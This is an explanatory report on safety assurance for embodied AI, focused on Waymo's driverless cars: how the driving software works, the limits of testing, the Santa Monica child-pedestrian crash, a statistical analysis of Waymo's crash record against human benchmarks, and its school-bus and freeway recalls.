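# Safety assurance and governance for embodied AI systems that act in the physical world

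## What embodied AI is and what it means to assure it

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts on the physical world through a machine such as a car or a robot. Some engineers call it physical AI. It includes driverless taxis, warehouse robots, inspection drones, household robots and some medical devices. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper that grew out of a panel of automotive and robotics specialists, distinguishes these systems from conventional factory machines, which repeat a set sequence in an orderly space. An embodied AI system chooses its next action based on what it senses, often with people close by.

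A robotaxi, for example, carries passengers on public streets with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, is the leading operator in the United States. A mobile warehouse robot carries goods down aisles where workers walk, other vehicles cross and the stock moves from day to day. A user can usually ask a chatbot again after a bad answer, but a car that misreads a junction cannot undo the movement it has already made.

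Assurance means showing, with evidence and argument, that an embodied AI system is safe enough to put among people, and keeping that evidence current once it is there. This is separate from making the system safe. A maker could in principle build a very safe robot but have no way to demonstrate its safety, and a regulator would then be unable to tell it from a dangerous one.

### From sensors to brakes

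On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside was travelling at 17 mph past a queue of stopped cars near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old pupil got out of the last car and hurried across the road behind a large SUV. The Waymo braked, hit her and stopped almost at once, and she walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US government's crash investigator, gives this account in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

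A chain of software connects the vehicle's first detection of the child to its braking. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024), the report of an expert seminar in Germany, describes the general pattern as "sense-understand-decide-act". Waymo has published enough about its own design to illustrate each step.

A self-driving car senses its surroundings with cameras, which read signs and the colours of traffic lights; lidar, which measures shape and distance with reflected laser pulses; and radar, which tracks speed and keeps working in heavy rain or fog. In the perception step, one neural network fuses these streams into a set of objects, such as SUVs and pedestrians, as Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains. A slower network, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model,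 interprets the scene as a whole, which matters when, for instance, a vehicle ahead is on fire and the car should turn around even if the lane beside it is clear. Both networks feed a third, which predicts where each road user will go next and plans a trajectory for the car. Before the trajectory reaches the steering and brakes, a separate layer checks it against physical limits and traffic law and can block it, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

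By Waymo's account, the chain worked quickly in Santa Monica. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the vehicle detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge from behind the SUV, and that it had slowed to below 6 mph when it hit the child. In Waymo's own model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

A warehouse robot runs a similar chain at lower speed. Its sensors detect a pair of legs at the end of a rack, its software classifies them as a worker and predicts that the worker will step into the aisle, and the planner commands the wheel motors to stop.

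Companies disagree about how many separate pieces the chain should have. In a modular design, each step is its own component, with an output that engineers can read. After a crash, they can check whether the perception component missed a pedestrian or the prediction component forecast that the pedestrian would stand still. In an end-to-end design, a single neural network takes in raw sensor data, puts out steering commands, and learns everything in between from examples. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing end-to-end designs. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the modular approach was "so much easier to debug" but that human values proved very hard to write down as code.

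Waymo says it tried pure end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety bar at its operating scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the standards Waymo recommends would also favour the company with the longest head start, and treats the question as open. The two camps may be more alike than they sound. Understanding AI notes that Waymo also trains its networks end to end, in the sense that error signals flow back through all of them, and that Wayve's published diagram includes a separate "safety expert sub-system". For assurance, whether a person can check some intermediate output matters more than whether a system is called end-to-end. Even Waymo's design allows only a partial check, because engineers can confirm that the list of objects is complete, but much of what one network passes to the next is in a format learned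 in training rather than chosen by people.

### Why requirements and tests fall short

The older way to make a machine safe is to write down what it must do, build it to do that, and test it against each requirement. If the brakes must engage within a certain time of a command, an engineer can identify the parts and code responsible and measure the delay.

Machine learning breaks the link between a written requirement and the code that satisfies it. Nobody writes the code that recognises a pedestrian. Training adjusts millions of parameters until the network's outputs match a large set of examples, so its behaviour comes from those examples. A requirement such as "detect construction workers" is written in words, while the network processes pixels, and Troubitsyna and colleagues call the mapping between the two an open challenge. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen,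 2024) gives the example of a system trained on too few images of people in yellow clothing, which may fail to recognise a worker in yellow as a construction worker, or even as a person. The system would still pass a test with workers in orange vests, and the engineers would have no particular reason to try yellow.

The road is also an open environment, meaning that nobody can list everything that will turn up on it. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) separates two difficulties. The first is the number of possible situations. Even twenty features of a scene, with five possible values each, give about 95 trillion combinations. The second is that a reasonably good system seldom fails, so almost all the data it gathers contain little information about failure.

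An ideal proof would show that the system is safe in every scenario the environment can produce. He and colleagues know of no self-driving car that meets this standard on real roads, and they propose a weaker target:

E[f(s)] < θ

Here s is a scenario, f(s) is 1 if the system fails in it and 0 if it does not, and the average E weights each scenario by how often it occurs. The left side is then the failure rate, and θ is the highest rate that society will accept. This requirement is more achievable, but it is still difficult to verify, because calculating the average requires knowing how often each scenario occurs, and the dangerous scenarios have the least data.

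How much this matters depends on how many different rare events there are and how often each occurs. Engineers call a situation an edge case if it is too rare to appear reliably in testing and the system may handle it badly. Koopman and Widen warn that road hazards may be heavy-tailed, meaning that there are a great many different ones and each is very uncommon. As an invented example, suppose there are 10,000 distinct hazards and a fleet meets each of them once in a billion miles on average, so that it meets one or another every 100,000 miles. After 200 million miles, a total that Waymo had passed by August 2026, the fleet will have met about 1,800 of them. Even if engineers fixed all of those perfectly, the fleet would still meet one of the other 8,200 about every 122,000 miles, so the repairs would have removed less than a fifth of the problem. If the hazards were instead few and fairly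 common, the fleet would meet nearly all of them in the same mileage.

Software updates also make it harder to use past miles as safety evidence. To improve its cars, Waymo uses Critic, an AI system that reviews their driving and flags poor behaviour. The company generates better alternatives as training data, retrains the software, tests it in simulation and releases it once it passes the company's internal safety framework. Some of the recorded miles were therefore driven by software no longer in use. Retraining can change a network's behaviour in situations the update wasn't meant to affect, so old miles count as evidence for a new version only if someone can argue that the versions are sufficiently alike.

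### Harm without a broken part

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Vehicle engineers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where "unreasonable" means unacceptable by society's moral standards. Whether a vehicle is safe therefore depends partly on a value judgement, which measurement cannot settle.

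The hazards that vehicle engineers have studied longest come from malfunctions, such as a burst brake line or an overheated processor, that stop the machine behaving as its designers intended. The international standard ISO 26262 covers these. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers vehicles that work as built but behave dangerously because the specification left something out or because the sensors and software are not good enough for the situation. Koopman and Widen mention a driving system that rolled through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph because its makers had programmed it to. They also describe a robotaxi that ran into the articulated bus it was following after tracking the front half and disregarding the rear half. The bus crash could be called a software defect or a misjudgement, and the boundary blurs in learned systems because there may be no written description of what the system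 was meant to do.

The Santa Monica crash raises a harder version of the same issue. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that a component failed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) to establish whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo's comparison with a human driver concerns the reaction once the child was visible. NHTSA's question also covers the seconds before, including whether a careful driver would have been doing 17 mph there at all. Traffic law does not settle that question, since the NTSB places the impact in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one.

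One way to reduce misjudgements is to use a system only in conditions it handles well. Its operating limits (its "operational design domain") are the conditions in which it is meant to work, such as types of road, weather and speeds. Waymo allowed its cars on freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas, and in November 2026 it withdrew them from freeways everywhere after California banned them from freeways in the state (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A company can enforce a limit like that with a map, but other limits are harder to enforce. Sudden heavy rain can put a car outside its limits in the middle of a trip, even when the forecast was sunny, and the car then has to detect this and get somewhere safe. Learned systems are bad at detecting such changes because a network has no dependable way to detect that a scene differs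 from its training in a way that matters.

### When nobody is at the wheel

In an ordinary car, the driver covers for all of these gaps. Koopman and Widen argue that without a driver, the machine must do several jobs that engineers never had to specify: coping with the unexpected, staying within limits, fitting in with other road users, and obeying legal and ethical constraints. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. Nobody showed conclusively that any of these incidents had injured a person. Some of the cars had stopped because they were uncertain, as their makers intended, but a car that stops to avoid a collision can still block a fire engine.

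People are still involved in the operation, though. After the Santa Monica crash, a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, contacted 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Remote assistance is information or advice that a distant human gives to a driverless vehicle, and the industry holds that the people who give it bear no responsibility for safety. Koopman rejects this in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*. He argues that when an agent tells a car whether a traffic light is red or green, the answer changes what the car does next, so the agent has a duty to take care. His argument is hard to reject for questions of that sort, because the alternative is to leave the responsibility with the computer, which is not a legal person and cannot bear it.

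Police have also had trouble communicating with driverless cars. When officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo in September 2025, they had to contact the company because there was no driver, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law*. In August 2026, Waymo used an officer's hand signals as an example of a scene that its language-trained network helps the car understand. That November, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because they might not stay stopped for such signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo had already fixed the fault in software when it filed the recall notice.

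California has begun to require companies that run driverless cars to take on some of a driver's duties. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an order. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains how an officer tickets an empty car. The officer may speak to the remote operator and leaves the notice with the vehicle's registration papers. The manufacturer must forward it to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous.

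### What is in dispute

Waymo maintains that there is no substitute for miles driven with nobody at the wheel, because they expose situations that test drivers and simulations can hide. *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* (James, 2026) quotes Koopman calling it a "big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety". They could both be right, since driving may be necessary without being enough. The open question is how much a good crash record proves and which dangers it misses, either because they are too rare to have appeared or because they fall on particular people. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology whose overall record would look excellent because it halves road deaths, even though it doubles deaths among pedestrians.

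There is also disagreement about where safety comes from. If these machines cause harm mainly because they cannot see or reason well enough, better models should prevent most of that harm, and models are improving fast. Troubitsyna and colleagues do not think better algorithms alone can do this, and Li and colleagues emphasise how an organisation manages updates, monitoring and accountability. Investigations of past crashes offer a way to test these views, because they record what the software failed to do and what the company knew and did.

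Regulators have to set requirements before any of this is settled. California requires 50,000 miles of testing for a light vehicle with a safety driver, another 50,000 without one, and a safety case, a structured written argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. On the invented figures above, a car would more likely than not complete either phase without meeting any of the 10,000 hazards. A mileage rule can screen out plainly unready systems, but beyond that regulators have to rely mostly on the safety case and on what they can find out once the cars are in service.

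## Waymo's crash record over 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo publishes a running comparison of those miles with human driving on surface streets in the same five areas. It shows 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer that injured anyone, and 82% fewer that set off an airbag in any vehicle. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, including those in which another driver hits a stationary Waymo.

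The table gives crashes per million miles, with Waymo's rate before the human one.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Serious injury or death | Any injury | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 / 0.10 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 / 0.15 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 84% |
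| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 / 0.22 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 87% |
| All five | 271.3 | 0.01 / 0.21 | 0.67 / 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's injury rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86 in every city, while the human rate varies more than threefold. The apparent reduction in any one city therefore depends heavily on the human rate, which Waymo had to construct.

### Intersections and rear-end crashes

The improvement varies by type of crash. Over this distance, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. Waymo had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with an expected 72 for human drivers, and 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. So far, Waymo's record does not show the pattern Koopman and Widen imagined, in which a technology improves average safety at the expense of pedestrians.

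Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is smaller for front-to-rear crashes, in which one vehicle runs into the back of another, than for injury crashes overall. Human drivers would have had 169 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, and Waymo had 88, a reduction of 48%. These crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers'.

Most of Waymo's rear-end crashes are probably cases of another vehicle hitting the Waymo. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by three researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, covers the roughly 50 million driverless miles that Waymo had driven by the end of 2024. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, though the uncertainty on that figure just about allows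 for no difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers the driverless cars of every company that reports to the federal government. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was struck, while the two numbers are equal for human drivers.

Driverless cars may still contribute to rear-end crashes, because a car that brakes abruptly is more likely to be hit from behind, even if the law blames the driver who hits it. Jang looked for signs of this and found that driverless cars in rear-end crashes were standing still at impact slightly less often than human-driven ones. That is weak reassurance about hard braking, since a car that brakes hard may well be moving when the car behind hits it.

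### Building the human benchmark

Waymo's comparison with human drivers focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, because the records of those crashes are more reliable for both groups. Total collision counts are not comparable. Until June 2025, federal rules required driverless operators to report any physical contact, while human drivers report only some of their crashes to the police. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

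The human benchmark starts from state police reports in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo counts the passenger vehicles that crashed on the kinds of road its cars use, excluding freeways, and divides that count by the miles people drove on those roads. It then makes two adjustments.

One correction accounts for crashes that are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so every 100 in police records represent about 147 actual crashes (100/0.68). Without this correction, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct for unreported airbag crashes or serious injuries because it has no good estimate of how many there are. If some of those also go unreported, the published reductions for them are too small.

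The other adjustment is for where in a city the cars drive. Robotaxis go where passengers want to go, which is often downtown, where everybody crashes more. Waymo divides the map into small cells and weights each by its own mileage:

benchmark = Σ wᵢhᵢ

Here hᵢ is the human crash rate in cell i, and wᵢ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there. In an invented example, a city's human drivers crash once per million miles in the suburbs and five times per million miles downtown. They do 80% of their driving in the suburbs, so their average is 1.8 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 4.2.

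Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, which nearly doubles the human rate. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo that drives 100 miles and collides with another car has done as well as either of them, but it would look twice as bad compared with one crash per 200 miles. In the United States in 2022, 5.9 million police-reported crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles.

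The effect of these choices seems to vary by city. The IIHS benchmark, which Teoh and colleagues built from police reports and federal mileage figures, does not correct for unreported crashes or weight by location. Without its 32% correction, Waymo's injury benchmark closely matches the IIHS one in Phoenix (about 1.3 per million miles) and Los Angeles (about 1.7). In San Francisco, however, Waymo's is about 4.6 and the IIHS figure is about 1.3. Much of that gap probably comes from geography. The IIHS region includes Oakland and other nearby areas, while Waymo's cars at the time mostly stayed within San Francisco, so the IIHS figure likely understates the human crash rate where Waymo drove.

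The Bay Area accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes that human drivers would have had. Replacing Waymo's benchmark there with the IIHS rate, corrected for unreported crashes, lowers the expected number across all five areas from about 1,024 to about 625. Waymo had about 183, so the reduction would still be 71% in a comparison biased against Waymo.

The human figures may also be somewhat old, since the data files that Waymo (2025) released in September have a benchmark labelled 2022. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo and human crashes from the same years. In their data, the human crash rate stayed between 3.8 and 4.4 per million miles from 2021 to 2024, so the benchmark's age cannot explain much of an 82% gap.

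### What three serious crashes can prove

Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes is a difference of 55 crashes. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had 3, two in the Bay Area and one in Phoenix. Three crashes are too few to support a precise percentage.

The usual way to handle this is to treat serious crashes as rare, independent events, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. If a fleet would have μ such crashes on average over this distance, the probability that it has exactly k is

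P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

A 95% interval contains every value of μ for which the observed count of 3 would not be unusually high or low. The lower limit is μ = 0.62, where three or more crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is μ = 8.77, where three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both limits by 58 puts Waymo's true rate between 1% and 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%.

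Waymo draws its own interval as error bars on a chart. It uses a slightly different formula (Clopper–Pearson), which also accounts for random variation in the human crash data. The two methods should still give almost the same answer, because human drivers covered billions of miles in these areas, and Waymo's demonstration shows that the interval hardly changes beyond about 100 million human miles.

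The interval accounts for chance, but not for a mistaken benchmark or missing crashes. If Waymo cannot obtain a police report in time, for example, it marks the crash's severity as unknown and leaves it out of the serious category. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90%. Only a large error in the benchmark would overturn the finding. At the top of the interval, Waymo would have had fewer than nine serious crashes, so the expected 58 would have to be more than six times too high before chance could explain the difference.

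Small numbers also explain why Waymo's record appears to have worsened. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.1 million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is now 0.67. But the earlier rate came from only about three crashes, and three crashes in that distance are compatible with any rate from 0.09 to 1.2. The current rate comes from about 183 crashes, and the 82% reduction it represents has an interval of only about three percentage points either way.

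### Deaths

Deaths are much rarer than serious injuries, and Waymo has not driven enough miles to measure their rate well. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers covering Waymo's 271.3 million miles would have had about six vehicles in fatal crashes.

Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. Human drivers would be expected to have 1.1 over the same distance, and the chance that they would have none is e^(−1.1), or about one in three. Waymo's record is therefore very weak evidence about its rate of fatal crashes.

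The same reasoning shows how far a fleet must drive without a death before it does count for something. If human drivers cause deaths at a rate r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). Setting that chance at 5% and solving for n gives

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, applied this formula to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. In June 2026, Waymo was within four million miles of that total, a distance its fleet drives in about a week.

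Driving 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died along the way. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Meeting the requirement would show only that a fleet is probably better than human drivers, not by how much. The requirement also depends on the human fatality rate chosen for comparison. RAND used deaths per mile on all roads. The IIHS figure counts each vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out freeways, which makes it about twice as high and cuts the requirement to about 136 million miles.

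Waymo says it has not driven enough to detect a difference in deaths, so it does not publish them separately. But its serious-injury category includes deaths, so at most three of its classified crashes can have been fatal, compared with six expected at the human rate. The interval for Waymo's rate would exclude the human rate if none or one had been fatal, but not if two or three had, so Waymo's caution is reasonable. Waymo also cites its simulated reconstructions of past fatal crashes, but those are predictions of how its software would have behaved.

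### Old software, freeways and snow

Waymo defends including miles driven by older software in its total. It argues that splitting the miles by software version would leave too few crashes in each group, and that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown so fast. It also says that researchers studying features such as automatic emergency braking routinely pool products from different manufacturers.

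The good record clearly does not come only from old software, though Waymo's successive releases allow just a partial check. In June 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 47 fewer serious crashes and 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, more than 220 million miles through March. Subtracting those totals from the later ones isolates about 50 million miles driven from April to June. Human drivers would have had about eight serious crashes in that quarter and Waymo seems to have had none, which on its own supports a reduction of at least 54%. The reduction in injury crashes was about the same as in the whole record. These figures are estimates, because both releases round their percentages and Waymo may have reclassified a few older crashes.

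A crash record cannot show whether a future version is safe or reveal a fault that has not yet hurt anyone. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether a release is ready.

Waymo left freeways out of both sides of the comparison because its cars had driven few miles on them, and none of the five areas gets much snow. The comparison is therefore fair, but it provides no evidence about driving on freeways or in snow. Quartz reports that critics cited by the Los Angeles Times also say the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. The record supports a claim about these cities' streets, and extending it to winter driving in a city like Minneapolis would take a separate argument.

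Waymo also cannot adjust for time of day, because mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages. This may make Waymo look worse in the comparison. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. That is consistent with Waymo's cars doing a larger share of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher.

Waymo's crash rates describe the service as it runs, including help from remote assistants, so they are not evidence about the software alone. Waymo maintains that its cars are autonomous despite this help, and it cites an independent audit of the remote assistance programme. The distinction hardly matters to someone crossing the street today. But if Waymo spread the same number of assistants over many more cars, the existing rates would be a less certain guide to the service's safety.

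### Empty cars

Part of the fall in injuries comes from robotaxis often traveling empty between passengers, rather than from how they drive. A human-driven car always contains at least one person who can get hurt, but in the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo cars in crashes had nobody inside. Of those 31 crashes, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% when someone was in the car.

Jang estimated how much empty cars contribute to the lower share of driverless crashes that injure someone, using driverless crashes severe enough to involve a notable injury, a tow truck or an airbag. Someone was hurt in 66% of human drivers' crashes of this kind, 28% of all driverless ones, and 44% of those in which the driverless car had passengers. Empty cars thus explain about 42% of the difference between human and driverless crashes. This comparison doesn't measure how often cars crash. As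 a rough test, if all Waymo's crashes had injured people as often as those of occupied cars did, it would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and the reduction would have been 72% instead of 82%.

Waymo answers that its count covers anyone hurt in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board. The reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, and it may be the most dependable number Waymo publishes because it doesn't depend on empty seats or on an estimate of unreported crashes.

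In September 2026, Waymo announced that at least 841 people had avoided injury, because its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same miles. That assumes each Waymo mile replaced a mile of human driving. Trips by passengers who would have taken the bus replace almost none, and neither do empty trips to the next pickup, which also add traffic. At 18% of the human injury rate, each Waymo mile has to displace at least 0.18 miles of human driving to avoid a net increase in injuries, whatever happens to total traffic. Waymo therefore uses the wrong test when it says that its service could cause a net increase in crashes only by raising total traffic by more than 80%. Its cars probably displace much more human driving than the minimum, but the number of injuries they have actually prevented is unknown.

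### The average driver

Waymo's human benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues point out that having a lower crash rate than this benchmark does not make a fleet "safe", and that it is equally legitimate to compare the cars with how well a human could drive. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate for that kind of driving.

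Waymo's three serious crashes would be compatible with no advantage over a sober, attentive driver only if such a driver had serious crashes at less than about a sixth of the average rate. For injury crashes of any kind, the threshold is about a fifth. Some drivers may be that good. Waymo does compare its software with a model of an attentive driver, as it did after the Santa Monica crash, but that comparison tests reactions in particular conflicts and does not give a crash rate per mile.

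*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared the crash rates of early driverless cars in San Francisco with those of human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo, with about a million driverless miles, had a lower crash rate than the human benchmark. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary then running robotaxis in the same city, had a much higher rate. The samples were small, but the results suggest that Waymo's record shouldn't be assumed to hold for driverless cars in general.

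### Who did the counting

Waymo supplies most of this evidence. Two peer-reviewed papers describe the company's own method: the comparison at 7.1 million miles and its successor, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered 56.7 million. Waymo also publishes the crash lists and mileage that others need to repeat the calculation. Peer reviewers can catch a bad method, but they do not normally check for crashes missing from the lists.

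The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of insurance claims. According to Waymo's summary, the first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. The second covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. It also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, to test whether the advantage came merely from driving newer vehicles, and found reductions of 86% and 90%. Claims are useful because they do not depend on whether anyone called the police, and because liability claims give some indication of who was responsible. However, both studies were collaborations with Waymo, and other insurers want more data. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an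 American insurers' trade association, is asking for credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses before its members price automated miles differently.

The IIHS study is the most substantial outside check. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal reports. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, of which 736 were crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had not carried expensive sensors and a company's name. At least two of the three reviewers had to agree that the person would have. Only 22% of the crashes met this test, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver. That gave Waymo 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, with an interval from 60% to 75%. The reduction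 was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher, but that figure was based on only two Waymo crashes. For injury crashes, the overall reduction was 81%, very close to the company's own 82%, although the two methods differ in almost every step.

Even this check relied on Waymo's own mileage figures, which nobody else has, and its own descriptions of the crashes. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had done the striking. When a language model classified the same crashes from the operators' written accounts, it agreed in only seven. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but the ones in this check relied on the same kind of text.

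Jang's own approach doesn't require mileage data because it compares the mix of crashes rather than their rate. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between one-fifth and just over one-half of the human share, depending on the definitions. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a much smaller share. Overstating mileage would make every type of crash look rarer in the same proportion, so it could not have produced this pattern. The comparison doesn't measure how often the cars crash overall, but it matches the intersection and single-vehicle results that Waymo reports.

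Other companies' crash rates can't be compared this way, because American law requires operators to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers enough mileage data. A regulator who receives ten crash reports from a new robotaxi company cannot tell whether they came from one million miles or 50 million. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system "isn't good enough" for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want operators to report their mileage by month and place, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.

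## Waymo's recalls for school buses and closed freeways

Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses and drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed, during a year in which the company's crash record remained excellent. Waymo issued recalls for both faults and installed new software, but both kinds of incident happened again. Nobody has reported a collision in the school-bus incidents or in the closed-lane incidents of October and November 2026, but federal investigators and California's regulator still acted on them.

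### School buses

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm. Drivers must stop and wait until it has finished. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a bus while children were getting off. The car had no safety driver, according to CBT News' *Waymo faces NHTSA probe after passing stopped school bus*. On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation into an estimated 2,000 cars. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason.

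Waymo's engineers were looking at the same problem that month. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced it to a software release of 20 August that most of the fleet received in mid-September. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and it had not caused this behaviour before. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. After that, the feature sometimes made a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus drive on, because the software calculated that the car was in the bus's way.

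Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and passed a school bus before its stop arm had folded. Engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. On 30 October an internal committee ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November. Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

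Austin's school district was recording violations by Waymo cars with cameras on its buses. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district had counted 19 violations when it asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were traveling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall.

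The violations continued after the recall. Education Week (2026) reported that Austin's count had reached 23 by late January 2026. On 6 November NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the recall's remedy was adequate. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the agency found that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March".

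Both statements can be true, and what they imply about the fix depends on dates and totals that NHTSA is keeping confidential. Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 in the eight weeks before the fix was complete and 60 afterwards. If the 60 were spread evenly over the 35 or so school weeks up to November 2026, the weekly number fell from five to under two. If all 60 came in the dozen school weeks before March, the weekly number stayed at five after the fix, and something later solved the problem. The lack of citations since March somewhat favors the second pattern. But a citation requires a camera or a police officer in the right place, and the first known incident did not lead to a citation, so Waymo's reply doesn't establish that the violations have stopped.

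### The remote agent's answer

The NTSB opened its own investigation of the Austin incidents on 23 January, the day of the Santa Monica crash. It has not yet determined a probable cause for any of the Austin incidents. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives a detailed preliminary account of one, in which a human made the decisive mistake.

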